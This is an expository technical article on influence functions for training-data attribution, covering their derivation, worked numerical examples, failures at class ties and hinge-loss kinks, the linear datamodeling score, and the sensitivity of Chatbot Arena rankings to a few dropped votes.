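# When influence functions give unreliable training-data attributions: ties, non-convex losses and small-perturbation errors

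## How influence functions turn a small change in weight into an attribution

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given output of the trained model. Influence functions, among the most widely studied tools for this, use first and second derivatives at the trained model to estimate how an output would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled examples, trace a model's errors to their source and decide which data to keep. Most modern neural networks violate at least some of the assumptions behind influence functions.

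In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They first removed 20 children who had not been readmitted from the training data, which left four children, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

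An attribution score estimates how a model's output would differ if a given example had not been in the training set. The direct way to measure this is to delete the example, retrain the model and subtract the old output from the new one. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example takes one training run per example, or 55,000 runs for the handwritten digits in another of Koh and Liang's tests. An influence function estimates the same effect using only the model already trained on the full set.

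Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an attribution score has a meaning only once someone has fixed which output to measure, what to do to the training example, and how the altered data produce a new model. The leave-one-out effect is measured by deleting the example and fully retraining the model. The influence function instead estimates the effect of an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, with the model re-optimised only near the old one. The hope is that the two results are close.

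The idea comes from robust statistics. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) measured how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang brought the idea into wide use in machine learning four decades later.

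### The derivation

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples and let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, a list of $p$ numbers. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient of a function, written $\nabla$, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a smooth minimum of $R$, every slope is zero. The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction away from $\hat\theta$. The output measure $f(\theta)$ is the single number, computed from the model, whose change one wants to attribute. Most attribution work uses the loss on a test example, but $f$ could also be a classifier's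 score for one class.

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs something continuous. So give one training example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original training loss. At $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the new term cancels $z$'s share of the average, leaving the summed loss on the other $n-1$ examples, divided by $n$. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ rescales the loss without moving its minimum, so the minimiser is the same as in training without $z$. Values in between partially remove $z$.

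Write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the parameters that minimise $R_\varepsilon$. The gradient vanishes there, which gives the condition

$$\nabla R(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

We generally can't solve this equation for $\theta(\varepsilon)$, but the implicit function theorem still gives us the derivative of $\theta(\varepsilon)$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to this problem in full. Suppose that a system of equations $G(\varepsilon, \theta) = 0$ holds at some starting point, that $G$ is continuously differentiable, and that the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $\theta$ is invertible at that point. Then for every $\varepsilon$ near the starting value there is exactly one solution $\theta(\varepsilon)$ close to the starting solution, and it varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$.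 Here $G$ is the left-hand side of the gradient condition, the starting point is $\varepsilon = 0$ with $\theta = \hat\theta$, and the matrix that must be invertible is the Hessian $H$.

Now differentiate the condition with respect to $\varepsilon$. The weight enters directly, as the factor in front of $\nabla L$, and also through $\theta(\varepsilon)$:

$$\nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) + \left[ \nabla^2 R(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) \right] \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = 0.$$

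Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the second term in the bracket and leaves $H$ alone, so that

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang reach the same line by a Taylor expansion, in a derivation they call "not fully rigorous". The expansion assumes that a differentiable path of solutions exists, and the theorem gives the conditions under which it does.

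The last step moves from parameters to the output. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes is its gradient times the rate at which the parameters change:

$$I_f(z) = \frac{d f(\theta(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $f$. Since removal means $\varepsilon = -1/n$, following the slope that far gives the predicted leave-one-out effect:

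$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{n} I_f(z),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters after retraining without $z$.

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the parameters. The pull tends to be strong when the model fits the example badly. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the resistance of the other training points. Where the average loss is nearly flat, even a weak pull moves the parameters a long way, because the movement barely raises the loss on the other examples. Finally, $\nabla f$ converts the movement into a change in the output. One can compute the product of $H^{-1}$ and $\nabla f$ once per output and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example, so the most computationally demanding step does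 not grow with the number of examples to score.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence. From here on, influence means the derivative of the output with respect to added weight, as in Koh and Liang, and the leave-one-out effect means the output after removal minus the output before. Positive influence predicts that removing the example will lower the output, so if the output is a test loss, an example with positive influence is harmful. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) subtracts weight instead of adding it, so its formula has no minus sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts weight, and notes the sign change in a footnote. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes its score as the effect of up-weighting an example, but its formula lacks the minus sign this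 requires. Combining a formula from one paper with an interpretation from another can therefore swap helpful and harmful examples.

### Four numbers by hand

The smallest useful example is a model that estimates the mean of the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its only parameter is the estimate $\theta$, and its loss on a data point $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient of the loss on $x$ is $\theta - x$, and the second derivative is 1 for every point, so $H = 1$. We use the estimate itself as the output measure $f$, so $\nabla f = 1$.

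For the data point 10 the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$, and its influence is $-1 \times 1 \times (-6) = 6$. Removal corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/4$, so the influence function predicts a change of $-1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is $-2$. The same arithmetic covers the other points:

| Number removed | Influence on the estimate | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
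| 1 | −3 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | +6 | −1.5 | −2 |

The predictions have the right signs and order, but every magnitude is a quarter too small. When 10 is the point whose weight changes, the exact path in this model is $\theta(\varepsilon) = (4 + 10\varepsilon)/(1 + \varepsilon)$. This path is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at $\varepsilon = 0$. Removing one of four data points takes away a quarter of the total weight, a large enough change for the tangent to differ noticeably from the curve. A simple correction turns $-1.5$ into $-2$ here. In Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits, each image carried only 1/55,000 of the weight, and the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for a regularised logistic regression.

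A different output measure can make the error larger. Suppose the output is the loss on a new data point, 5. Before removal, that loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(5-4)^2 = 0.5$, and its gradient with respect to the estimate is $4 - 5 = -1$. By the chain rule, multiplying this gradient by the predicted movement of $-1.5$ gives a predicted rise of 1.5. The estimate actually drops to 2 and the loss becomes 4.5, a rise of 4. The prediction misses more than half of this rise because the loss is nonlinear in the estimate, and the estimate is itself nonlinear in the weight.

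### Comparing scores with retrained models

The table compares predictions with the effects of single removals. This is easy for four numbers but hard for a neural network, because removing one example out of thousands usually shifts the output by less than the random variation between two training runs. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test that removes many examples at once and has become a standard measure.

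To compute it, one draws a number of random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the data, trains a model on each subset, and records the output $f$ of each model. The attribution method supplies a prediction for each subset as well, namely the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it:

$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i.$$

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the real outputs and the predictions. It equals 1 if both rank the subsets in the same order, is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and equals $-1$ if one ranking reverses the other. A method's score is its average LDS over many test examples. Adding up individual scores suits influence functions because a first-order estimate treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable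 estimate. Using 100 subsets, each with half of the data, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, measured values from 0.43, for a larger network on photographs of food, to 0.50, for a small network on handwritten digits.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the scale of the predicted effects. The four numbers have six subsets of size two. The subset with the lowest mean, 1.5, contains 1 and 2, whose influences sum to $-5$. The subset with the highest mean, 6.5, contains 3 and 10, whose influences sum to $+5$. The other four subsets also fall in the same order by mean and by summed influence, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though every entry in the table understates the true effect of a removal. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this matters in practice, since common approximations to the Hessian can give predictions that correlate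 well with the true outcomes but get the size of the change wrong by a large factor. The LDS does depend on sign, and the opposite sign convention would give the same scores an LDS of $-1$.

### The assumptions, in order

Sindlinger and colleagues write that neural networks usually violate the conditions under which the formula is well defined. Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts, which they trace to the existence of many minima, a constant that practitioners add to make the Hessian invertible, approximate solving with that Hessian, straight-line extrapolation, and stopping training early. All five correspond to steps in the derivation, which also needs an output with a usable gradient. Each assumption can be shown to fail using the same four numbers.

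1. The output and the loss are differentiable. The chain rule uses $\nabla f$, and the Hessian uses second derivatives of the loss. Let the output be 1 if the estimate exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Removing the 10 takes the estimate from 4 to 2 and the output from 1 to 0. Near 4, however, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero and the influence function predicts no change whatever. Accuracy measures have this defect in general. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, rejects accuracy on pairs of sentences as an output for this reason and substitutes a smooth loss.

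2. The training loss has a unique minimum. Writing $\theta(\varepsilon)$ presumes that "the parameters that minimise the loss" picks out one thing. Replace the squared error with the absolute error $|x - \theta|$, and every estimate from 2 to 3 minimises the average loss on 1, 2, 3 and 10. Koh and Liang exclude such cases by assuming a strictly convex loss, one that lies strictly below the chord between any two of its points and so has at most one minimum, although the implicit function theorem asks for less.

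3. The Hessian is invertible and known. Between 2 and 3 the absolute-error loss is flat, its second derivative is zero, and $H^{-1}$ does not exist. Derivations often fold this assumption into the previous one: *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, treats strict convexity as enough to guarantee an invertible Hessian. It is not quite enough. The function $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, and its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Even an invertible Hessian may be too large to write down. For the 7,840 parameters of Koh and Liang's digit classifier it has about 61 million entries, and for a model with a billion parameters it would have $10^{18}$, so in large models everyone works with an approximation.

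4. A tiny change in weight can stand for a full removal. The derivative describes what happens as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the prediction applies it at $-1/n$. This is the only assumption that the original four-number example violates, and the cost was the difference between $-1.5$ and $-2$.

5. Training reaches the minimum. The derivation starts from $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Suppose instead that training consists of one gradient step from $\theta = 0$ with step size ½. On all four numbers it stops at 2, halfway to the mean, and on 1, 2 and 3 it stops at 1, so the real effect of removing the 10 is $-1$. The formula, evaluated at the stopping point 2, predicts $-2$. Some recent work avoids the assumption by redefining the target. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses the name "influence function" for the derivative of the output through the training run itself, step by step, wherever that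 run happens to end. In deep learning that derivative has no closed form, and computing it means differentiating through every update.

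## Class ties and loss kinks, where the gradient does not exist

For a fixed input, a classifier with parameters $\theta$ computes a score $s_k(\theta)$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. This predicted class, the argmax of the scores, is usually the output that people want explained, but, like accuracy, it has zero gradient away from ties. The scores change continuously with the parameters, so a class that leads at $\hat\theta$ keeps its lead under any small enough change, and every training example has zero influence on the predicted class. Where two classes tie for the highest score, the predicted class jumps and has no gradient.

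Zero is the correct derivative of the predicted label, but it is useless as an attribution. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, describe a logistic regression that wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative. Removing one of the 6,920 training reviews would reverse the label: "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The favourable review also mentioned sex and drugs, but the two seem to have had nothing else in common. The influence of that training review on the predicted label is zero, the same as for the other 6,919.

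Outputs other than the label can also lack a gradient at a tie, depending on which classes tie. The table uses three classes, A, B and C, whose scores are smooth functions of the parameters. The hard margin of A is A's score minus the higher of the other two.

| Scores of A, B, C | Predicted label | Highest score | Hard margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | jumps | kink | smooth |
| 3, 1, 1 | constant | smooth | kink |
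| 3, 2.99, 1 | constant over a tiny range | smooth over a tiny range | smooth |
| 3, 1.01, 0.99 | constant | smooth | smooth over a tiny range |

A tie for the lead between A and B puts no kink in the hard margin of A, which near the tie is A's score minus B's. It can put one in the model's confidence, meaning the probability of whichever class it predicts. With two classes and a probability $p$ for one of them, the confidence is $\max(p, 1-p)$, which has a kink at $p = 1/2$ and rises whichever way $p$ moves from there. A tie between the runners-up puts a kink in the margin without affecting the label or the confidence. In the last two rows every gradient exists, but a small change in the parameters can make the gradient wrong.

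### The slope of a maximum

Each kink in the table comes from taking a maximum. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives the slope of a maximum in any direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) includes a version for a maximum over any compact set of options, even an infinite one. For a finite list of classes, let $\phi(\theta) = \max_k s_k(\theta)$ and let $M(\theta)$ be the set of classes that reach the maximum. If every score has a continuous gradient, the slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is

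$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \lim_{t \downarrow 0} \frac{\phi(\theta + t h) - \phi(\theta)}{t} = \max_{k \in M(\theta)} h^\top \nabla s_k(\theta).$$

The finite case is easy to prove. A class below the maximum is still below it after a short enough step, so only the classes in $M(\theta)$ can attain the new maximum. They all start from the same value, and to first order class $k$ gains $t\, h^\top \nabla s_k(\theta)$. The class with the largest gain attains the new maximum.

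The function $\phi$ has a gradient at $\theta$ only if a single vector $v$ gives its slope in every direction, so that $\phi'(\theta; h) = h^\top v$ for all $h$. Reversing the direction must then reverse the sign of the slope. When only one class reaches the maximum, $v$ is that class's gradient. When classes $j$ and $k$ tie and their gradients differ, let $h = \nabla s_j - \nabla s_k$. The slope along $h$ is at least $h^\top \nabla s_j$, and the slope along $-h$ is at least $-h^\top \nabla s_k$. Their sum is at least $\|h\|^2 > 0$, but it would be zero if the gradient existed. So at a tie, the gradient exists only if all the tied classes have the same gradient.

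The theorem assumes smooth scores. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general theorem that covers this case, based on Clarke's extension of the directional derivative to functions with kinks.

### A margin that falls either way

Let the scores of A, B and C be 3, 1 and 1, and let a change in the parameters add $t$ to B's score and subtract $t$ from C's. The hard margin of A is then

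$$m(t) = 3 - \max(1 + t,\, 1 - t) = 2 - |t|.$$

The margin falls whether $t$ is positive or negative, because one of the runners-up always moves closer to A. By Danskin's theorem, the maximum has slope $+1$ in both directions, so the margin has slope $-1$ in both.

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule to each operation, still returns a number here. A program that treats B as the runner-up differentiates $3 - (1 + t)$ and returns $-1$. A program that picks C returns $+1$, and one that splits the gradient evenly between tied scores returns 0. None of these is a programming error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the part of Danskin's theorem that covers convex functions, for which the subgradients of a maximum are the gradients of all the maximisers and every weighted average of them. For $\max(1+t, 1-t)$ at $t = 0$,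 these are all the numbers from $-1$ to $1$. A subgradient guarantees only that a line through the kink with that slope never rises above the function. Influence functions require a line that closely follows the function on both sides of the point, and no line does this at a kink.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, and giving one of them extra weight $\varepsilon$ produces $t = 20\varepsilon$. Removing that example means $\varepsilon = -1/100$, so $t = -0.2$ and the margin falls from 2 to 1.8. With B as the runner-up, the reported influence is $-1 \times 20 = -20$, which predicts that removal raises the margin by 0.2. This is the right size but the wrong sign. With C as the runner-up, the prediction is correct for removal but has the wrong sign for adding weight.

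One can repair the sign by giving up the gradient and using a one-sided slope. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, start from the definition in robust statistics, where influence is the limit of a ratio as the perturbation shrinks to zero. At a kink, this limit has one value for perturbations that add weight and another for those that take it away. Leave-one-out effects need the second. To first order, removal moves the parameters in the direction $h = H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, and the slope of the hard margin of class $y$ in that direction is

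$$m'(\hat\theta; h) = h^\top \nabla s_y(\hat\theta) - \max_{k \in M} h^\top \nabla s_k(\hat\theta),$$

where $M$ now contains the tied runners-up. The cost is one extra product with the inverse Hessian for each additional tied class.

The one-sided slope also has a drawback, because the effects of removing individual examples do not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a second training example shifts $t$ in the opposite direction, so that its removal gives $t = +0.2$. Removing either example alone lowers the margin by 0.2, so the individual effects sum to $-0.4$. Removing both leaves $t$ at zero and the margin at 2, so the joint effect is 0. Shrinking all the changes by a factor of a thousand would not help, because the kink has the same shape at every scale. The linear datamodeling score assumes that the scores of individual examples add up, and no set of scores can satisfy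 that assumption here.

The same sign mistake has been made in adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small distortion of each input, so that the loss is a maximum over distortions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* claimed, as a corollary to Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers this maximum. The paper showed that the maximum rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. The example of the tied runners-up refutes this inference. Their maximum is $1 + |t|$ and the gradient taken at B is $+1$, so a step against it makes $t$ negative, which raises C and with it the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample that holds for every learning rate. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion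 of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, a step that makes a model less sensitive to one distortion may make it more sensitive to others.

The practical effect of this is less clear. Latorre and colleagues derived a better direction from a correct reading of the theorem, and robustness rose faster with it early in training on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Yet the usual method did better for networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. Training can also recover from a bad step on the next one, whereas an attribution uses the gradient at a single point, so no later step can correct the error.

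### Kinks in the training loss

The training loss can have kinks as well as the output, and these affect both the Hessian and the gradient of the training example. The standard example is the hinge loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with weights $w$. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, let $s = y\, w^\top x$, which is positive when the model classifies $x$ correctly. The loss is $\max(0, 1 - s)$, which is zero when $s \ge 1$, where the model classifies $x$ correctly with room to spare, and rises linearly as $s$ falls below 1. The kink is at $s = 1$, for points exactly on the SVM's margin.

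A version with one parameter shows what goes wrong. Take two training points, both with label $+1$, at $x = 1$ and $x = \tfrac12$, and minimise

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac14\theta^2 + \tfrac12\left[\max(0,\, 1-\theta) + \max(0,\, 1-\tfrac12\theta)\right].$$

The first term is a regulariser, so removing a data point does not change it. The slope of $J$ is $-\tfrac14$ just below $\theta = 1$ and $+\tfrac14$ just above it, so the minimum is at $\theta = 1$, on the kink of the point $x = 1$. Removing $x = \tfrac12$ and minimising again still gives $\theta = 1$, so the true effect of removal is zero.

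The hinge has no curvature on either side of its kink, so the only second derivative comes from the regulariser, and $H = \tfrac12$. The gradient of the loss on $x = \tfrac12$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the point's influence on $\theta$ is 1, and the influence formula predicts that removing the point will move $\theta$ by $-0.5$. In fact, $\theta$ does not move, because the kink at $\theta = 1$ holds it in place, and the second derivative does not capture the kink.

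Koh and Liang met this problem with a linear SVM that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the kink to zero by hand, picked a test image that the model had got wrong, and retrained without each of the 100 most influential training images in turn. The formula considerably overestimated the changes in test loss. They then kept the trained weights and replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

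$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s, t) = t \log\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. They report no correlation for the original hinge. With $t = 0.001$, the Pearson correlation between the predicted changes and the actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95, and with $t = 0.1$ it was 0.91. Other test images showed a similar trend.

Smoothing replaces the kink with curvature. The second derivative of the smooth hinge at $s = 1$ is $1/(4t)$, which is 250 for $t = 0.001$. In the small SVM this raises $H$ from 0.5 to 125.5, so the formula now predicts almost no movement.

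| Point removed | Actual change in θ | Original hinge | Smoothed, t = 0.001 | Smoothed, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = ½ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.002 | −0.14 |
| x = 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.14 |

The second row shows an error that smoothing does not fix. Removing the point $x = 1$ also removes the kink at $\theta = 1$, and the parameter drops to 0.5, but the smoothed formula still counts the removed point's curvature. The error comes from using a tiny change in weight to predict the effect of full removal. In the original problem, the weight on $x = 1$ can fall by half before $\theta$ moves at all. Koh and Liang's good correlations suggest that the effect was mild in their data, probably because each image contributed little of the total curvature.

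The smoothing width $t$ has to suit the precision of training. Suppose an optimiser stops slightly early and leaves a point at $s = 1.01$ instead of $s = 1$. With $t = 0.001$, the second derivative there is about 0.05 instead of 250, and the formula again leaves out the effect of the kink. With $t = 0.1$, the same error has little effect, but the wider smoothing makes the kink constrain the parameter less, as the last column of the table shows.

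Koh and Liang propose the same substitution for other models with kinks, and they point out that the hinge resembles ReLU. Their SVM experiment supports the idea for a linear model with a convex, regularised loss. It does not show whether the substitution works in a ReLU network, where a kink in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Their convolutional network did not test this either, because it used tanh, a smooth activation.

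### How often ties matter

The common reply that exact ties have probability zero would be correct if the parameters were a random draw from a smooth distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* makes this probability-zero argument about networks with ReLU and max-pooling units, saying that the points without a derivative form a set of measure zero, so "we will never encounter the problematic points".

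The reply fails for kinks in the training loss, because trained parameters are not such a draw. A minimum tends to lie where the slope changes sign abruptly, so a range of training sets can lead to the same kink. In the small SVM, the minimum stays at $\theta = 1$ for every weight on $x = \tfrac12$ from zero up to twice its original value.

The reply is much stronger for ties between scores, because nothing in ordinary training makes two runner-up scores exactly equal. Rounding still produces some ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two scores in that range can differ by almost that much and still round to the same value. But the reply's main weakness is that a near-tie causes nearly the same error as an exact tie.

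The prediction can still have the wrong sign when two scores are only nearly tied. If the scores are 3, 1.01 and 0.99 instead of 3, 1 and 1, B is the only runner-up and the hard margin has a gradient. Removing the same training example as before lowers B by 0.2 and raises C by 0.2. Based on the gradient, the margin should rise by 0.2, from 1.99 to 2.19. But C overtakes B after a twentieth of that change, and the margin falls to 1.81.

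What matters is the gap between the scores relative to how far removal moves them. Let $I_B$ and $I_C$ be the influences of an example on the scores of B and C. Removal changes the scores by about $-I_B/n$ and $-I_C/n$, so C overtakes B if

$$\frac{I_B - I_C}{n} > s_B - s_C.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.02. The same test applies to the predicted label if the leading class replaces B and its closest rival replaces C. The test relies on first-order estimates of the individual scores, but the scores are smooth even where their maximum is not.

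An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the runner-up class does change on real data. They trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, and computed how a single gradient step on one training example changes the output for a test image. They then ranked the training examples by the true change and by the first-order prediction. When the output was a logit, the model's raw score for one class, the two rankings agreed well at all step sizes. When the output was the hard margin, the rankings agreed less as the steps grew. Every logit in this model is a linear function of the parameters, so the first-order prediction for the hard margin is exact until another class becomes the runner-up. The decline in agreement must therefore come from changes of runner-up.

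For predicted labels, Yang and colleagues measured how many training examples have to go before a label flips. They worked with five two-class text tasks and regularised logistic regression. Their method computes each example's influence on the predicted probability, which is smooth, and adds up the largest effects until the total should carry the probability across the threshold, usually one half. A refined version then updates the parameters and searches for a smaller set. Finally they removed the set and retrained. With word counts as features, the refined version gave these results:

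| Task | Training examples | Test labels with a set found | Test labels that flipped on retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% | 91% | 177 |

An influence function for the label itself would have predicted no flips in any of these tasks. Computing influence on the probability and then applying the threshold found sets predicted to flip most labels in four of the five tasks, and these sets usually did flip them. This method was less reliable with features from the language model BERT. With BERT features for tweets, it found a set for 90% of labels, but only 68% of all labels flipped, so about a quarter of the predicted flips did not happen.

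The zero gradient's prediction of "no change" is also right for most labels and most single removals, because the sets average more than a hundred examples. But the prediction is the same for every example, so it gives no ranking. The model's confidence alone doesn't identify the fragile labels either. Yang and colleagues found that confidence and set size were correlated, but that removing a fairly small set could flip many predictions made with moderate or high confidence. This fits the inequality above, where a wide gap offers little protection if a few examples have a large influence on it.

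Rankings are also argmaxes, and some are far more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)})$. The language model with the highest fitted score ranks first. Huang and colleagues computed the influence of every vote on the difference between two scores, dropped the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to see whether the order changed.

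Dropping two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped first and second place, both held by versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked far below it, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have large gradients because the fitted model gives them a low probability. Lack of data does not explain the swap, since one of the two leaders had been in more comparisons than any other model. Other rankings took more dropped votes to overturn: 28 of 29,845 for models that handle images, 61 of 24,469 for models that search the web, and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) for the expert judgements in MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions. The refitting confirms every reported swap, though the search may miss smaller sets of votes.

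Huang and colleagues saw no exact ties among the fitted scores, so the argument that ties have probability zero holds for this ranking, but dropping a few votes can still change the order. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap. Dropping 29 votes changed the group in first place there. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight data sets, which included basketball and tennis results, the leader kept first place in every trial. A near-tie at the top is therefore a minor problem for estimating how the ranking would look with slightly less data, but a serious one for attribution, where the aim is to find the few votes that decide the order.

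## Replacing the predicted label with a loss, a logit or a margin

The predicted label has no usable gradient, so people who want to explain it attribute a smoother number computed from the same class scores. Four such numbers are common. For a test input with true class $y$, let $s_k$ be the score of class $k$, and let $p = e^{s_y} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$ be the model's probability for $y$.

- The logit is the score itself, $s_y$.
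- The query loss is $-\log p$, the usual training loss evaluated on the test input.
- The hard margin is $s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k$, the lead of class $y$ over its strongest rival.
- The soft margin is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $s_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s_k}$.

The hard margin is the closest to the predicted label, because it changes sign exactly when $y$ becomes or stops being the highest-scoring class. The soft margin smooths out the hard margin's kinks by replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With $K$ classes, this lowers the margin by at most $\log(K-1)$.

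These measures can disagree about which training example matters most, even when every effect is computed exactly. Suppose a model gives classes A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, and A is the true class. Removing training example P, Q or R changes the scores as follows.

| Removed | New scores of A, B, C | Change in logit | Change in hard margin | Change in soft margin | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
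| P | 2, 1.4, 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.31 | +0.11 |
| Q | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +0.14 |
| R | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted label is A in every row. Removing R has the largest effect on the logit, but it lowers all three scores equally and so leaves every probability unchanged. Removing P has the largest effect on the hard margin, which compares A only with its strongest rival. Removing Q has the largest effect on the soft margin and the loss, which depend on all the rivals.

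### Why the loss and the soft margin agree

The last two columns of the table rank the examples in the same order because the loss depends on the scores only through the soft margin $m$:

$$L = -\log p = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right).$$

A lower margin always means a higher loss, so the removal that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Li and colleagues prove the general rule that a strictly increasing transformation of the output measure leaves the exact ranking for a test input unchanged, which applies here once the sign of the loss is flipped. Influence functions preserve this agreement because, by the chain rule, $\nabla L = -(1-p)\nabla m$, so switching from margin to loss multiplies the influence of every training example by the same number.

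That number differs from one test input to the next, so the agreement can fail when one adds up influence over a whole test set. The loss gives an input with $p = 0.5$ fifty times the weight of an input with $p = 0.99$, while the soft margin weights them equally. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* deliberately weights inputs as the loss does, to concentrate on sentence pairs where the model only weakly prefers the grammatical sentence. Retraining supported this choice of stand-in for accuracy. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the study removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing similar random sentences.

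A linear approximation can also be less accurate for the loss than for the soft margin. Suppose a test input has $p = 0.99$ and removing some data lowers its soft margin by 3. Even if the influence function predicts this fall perfectly, it will predict that the loss rises by only $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$. The true rise is about 0.17, because the loss rises faster as the margin shrinks.

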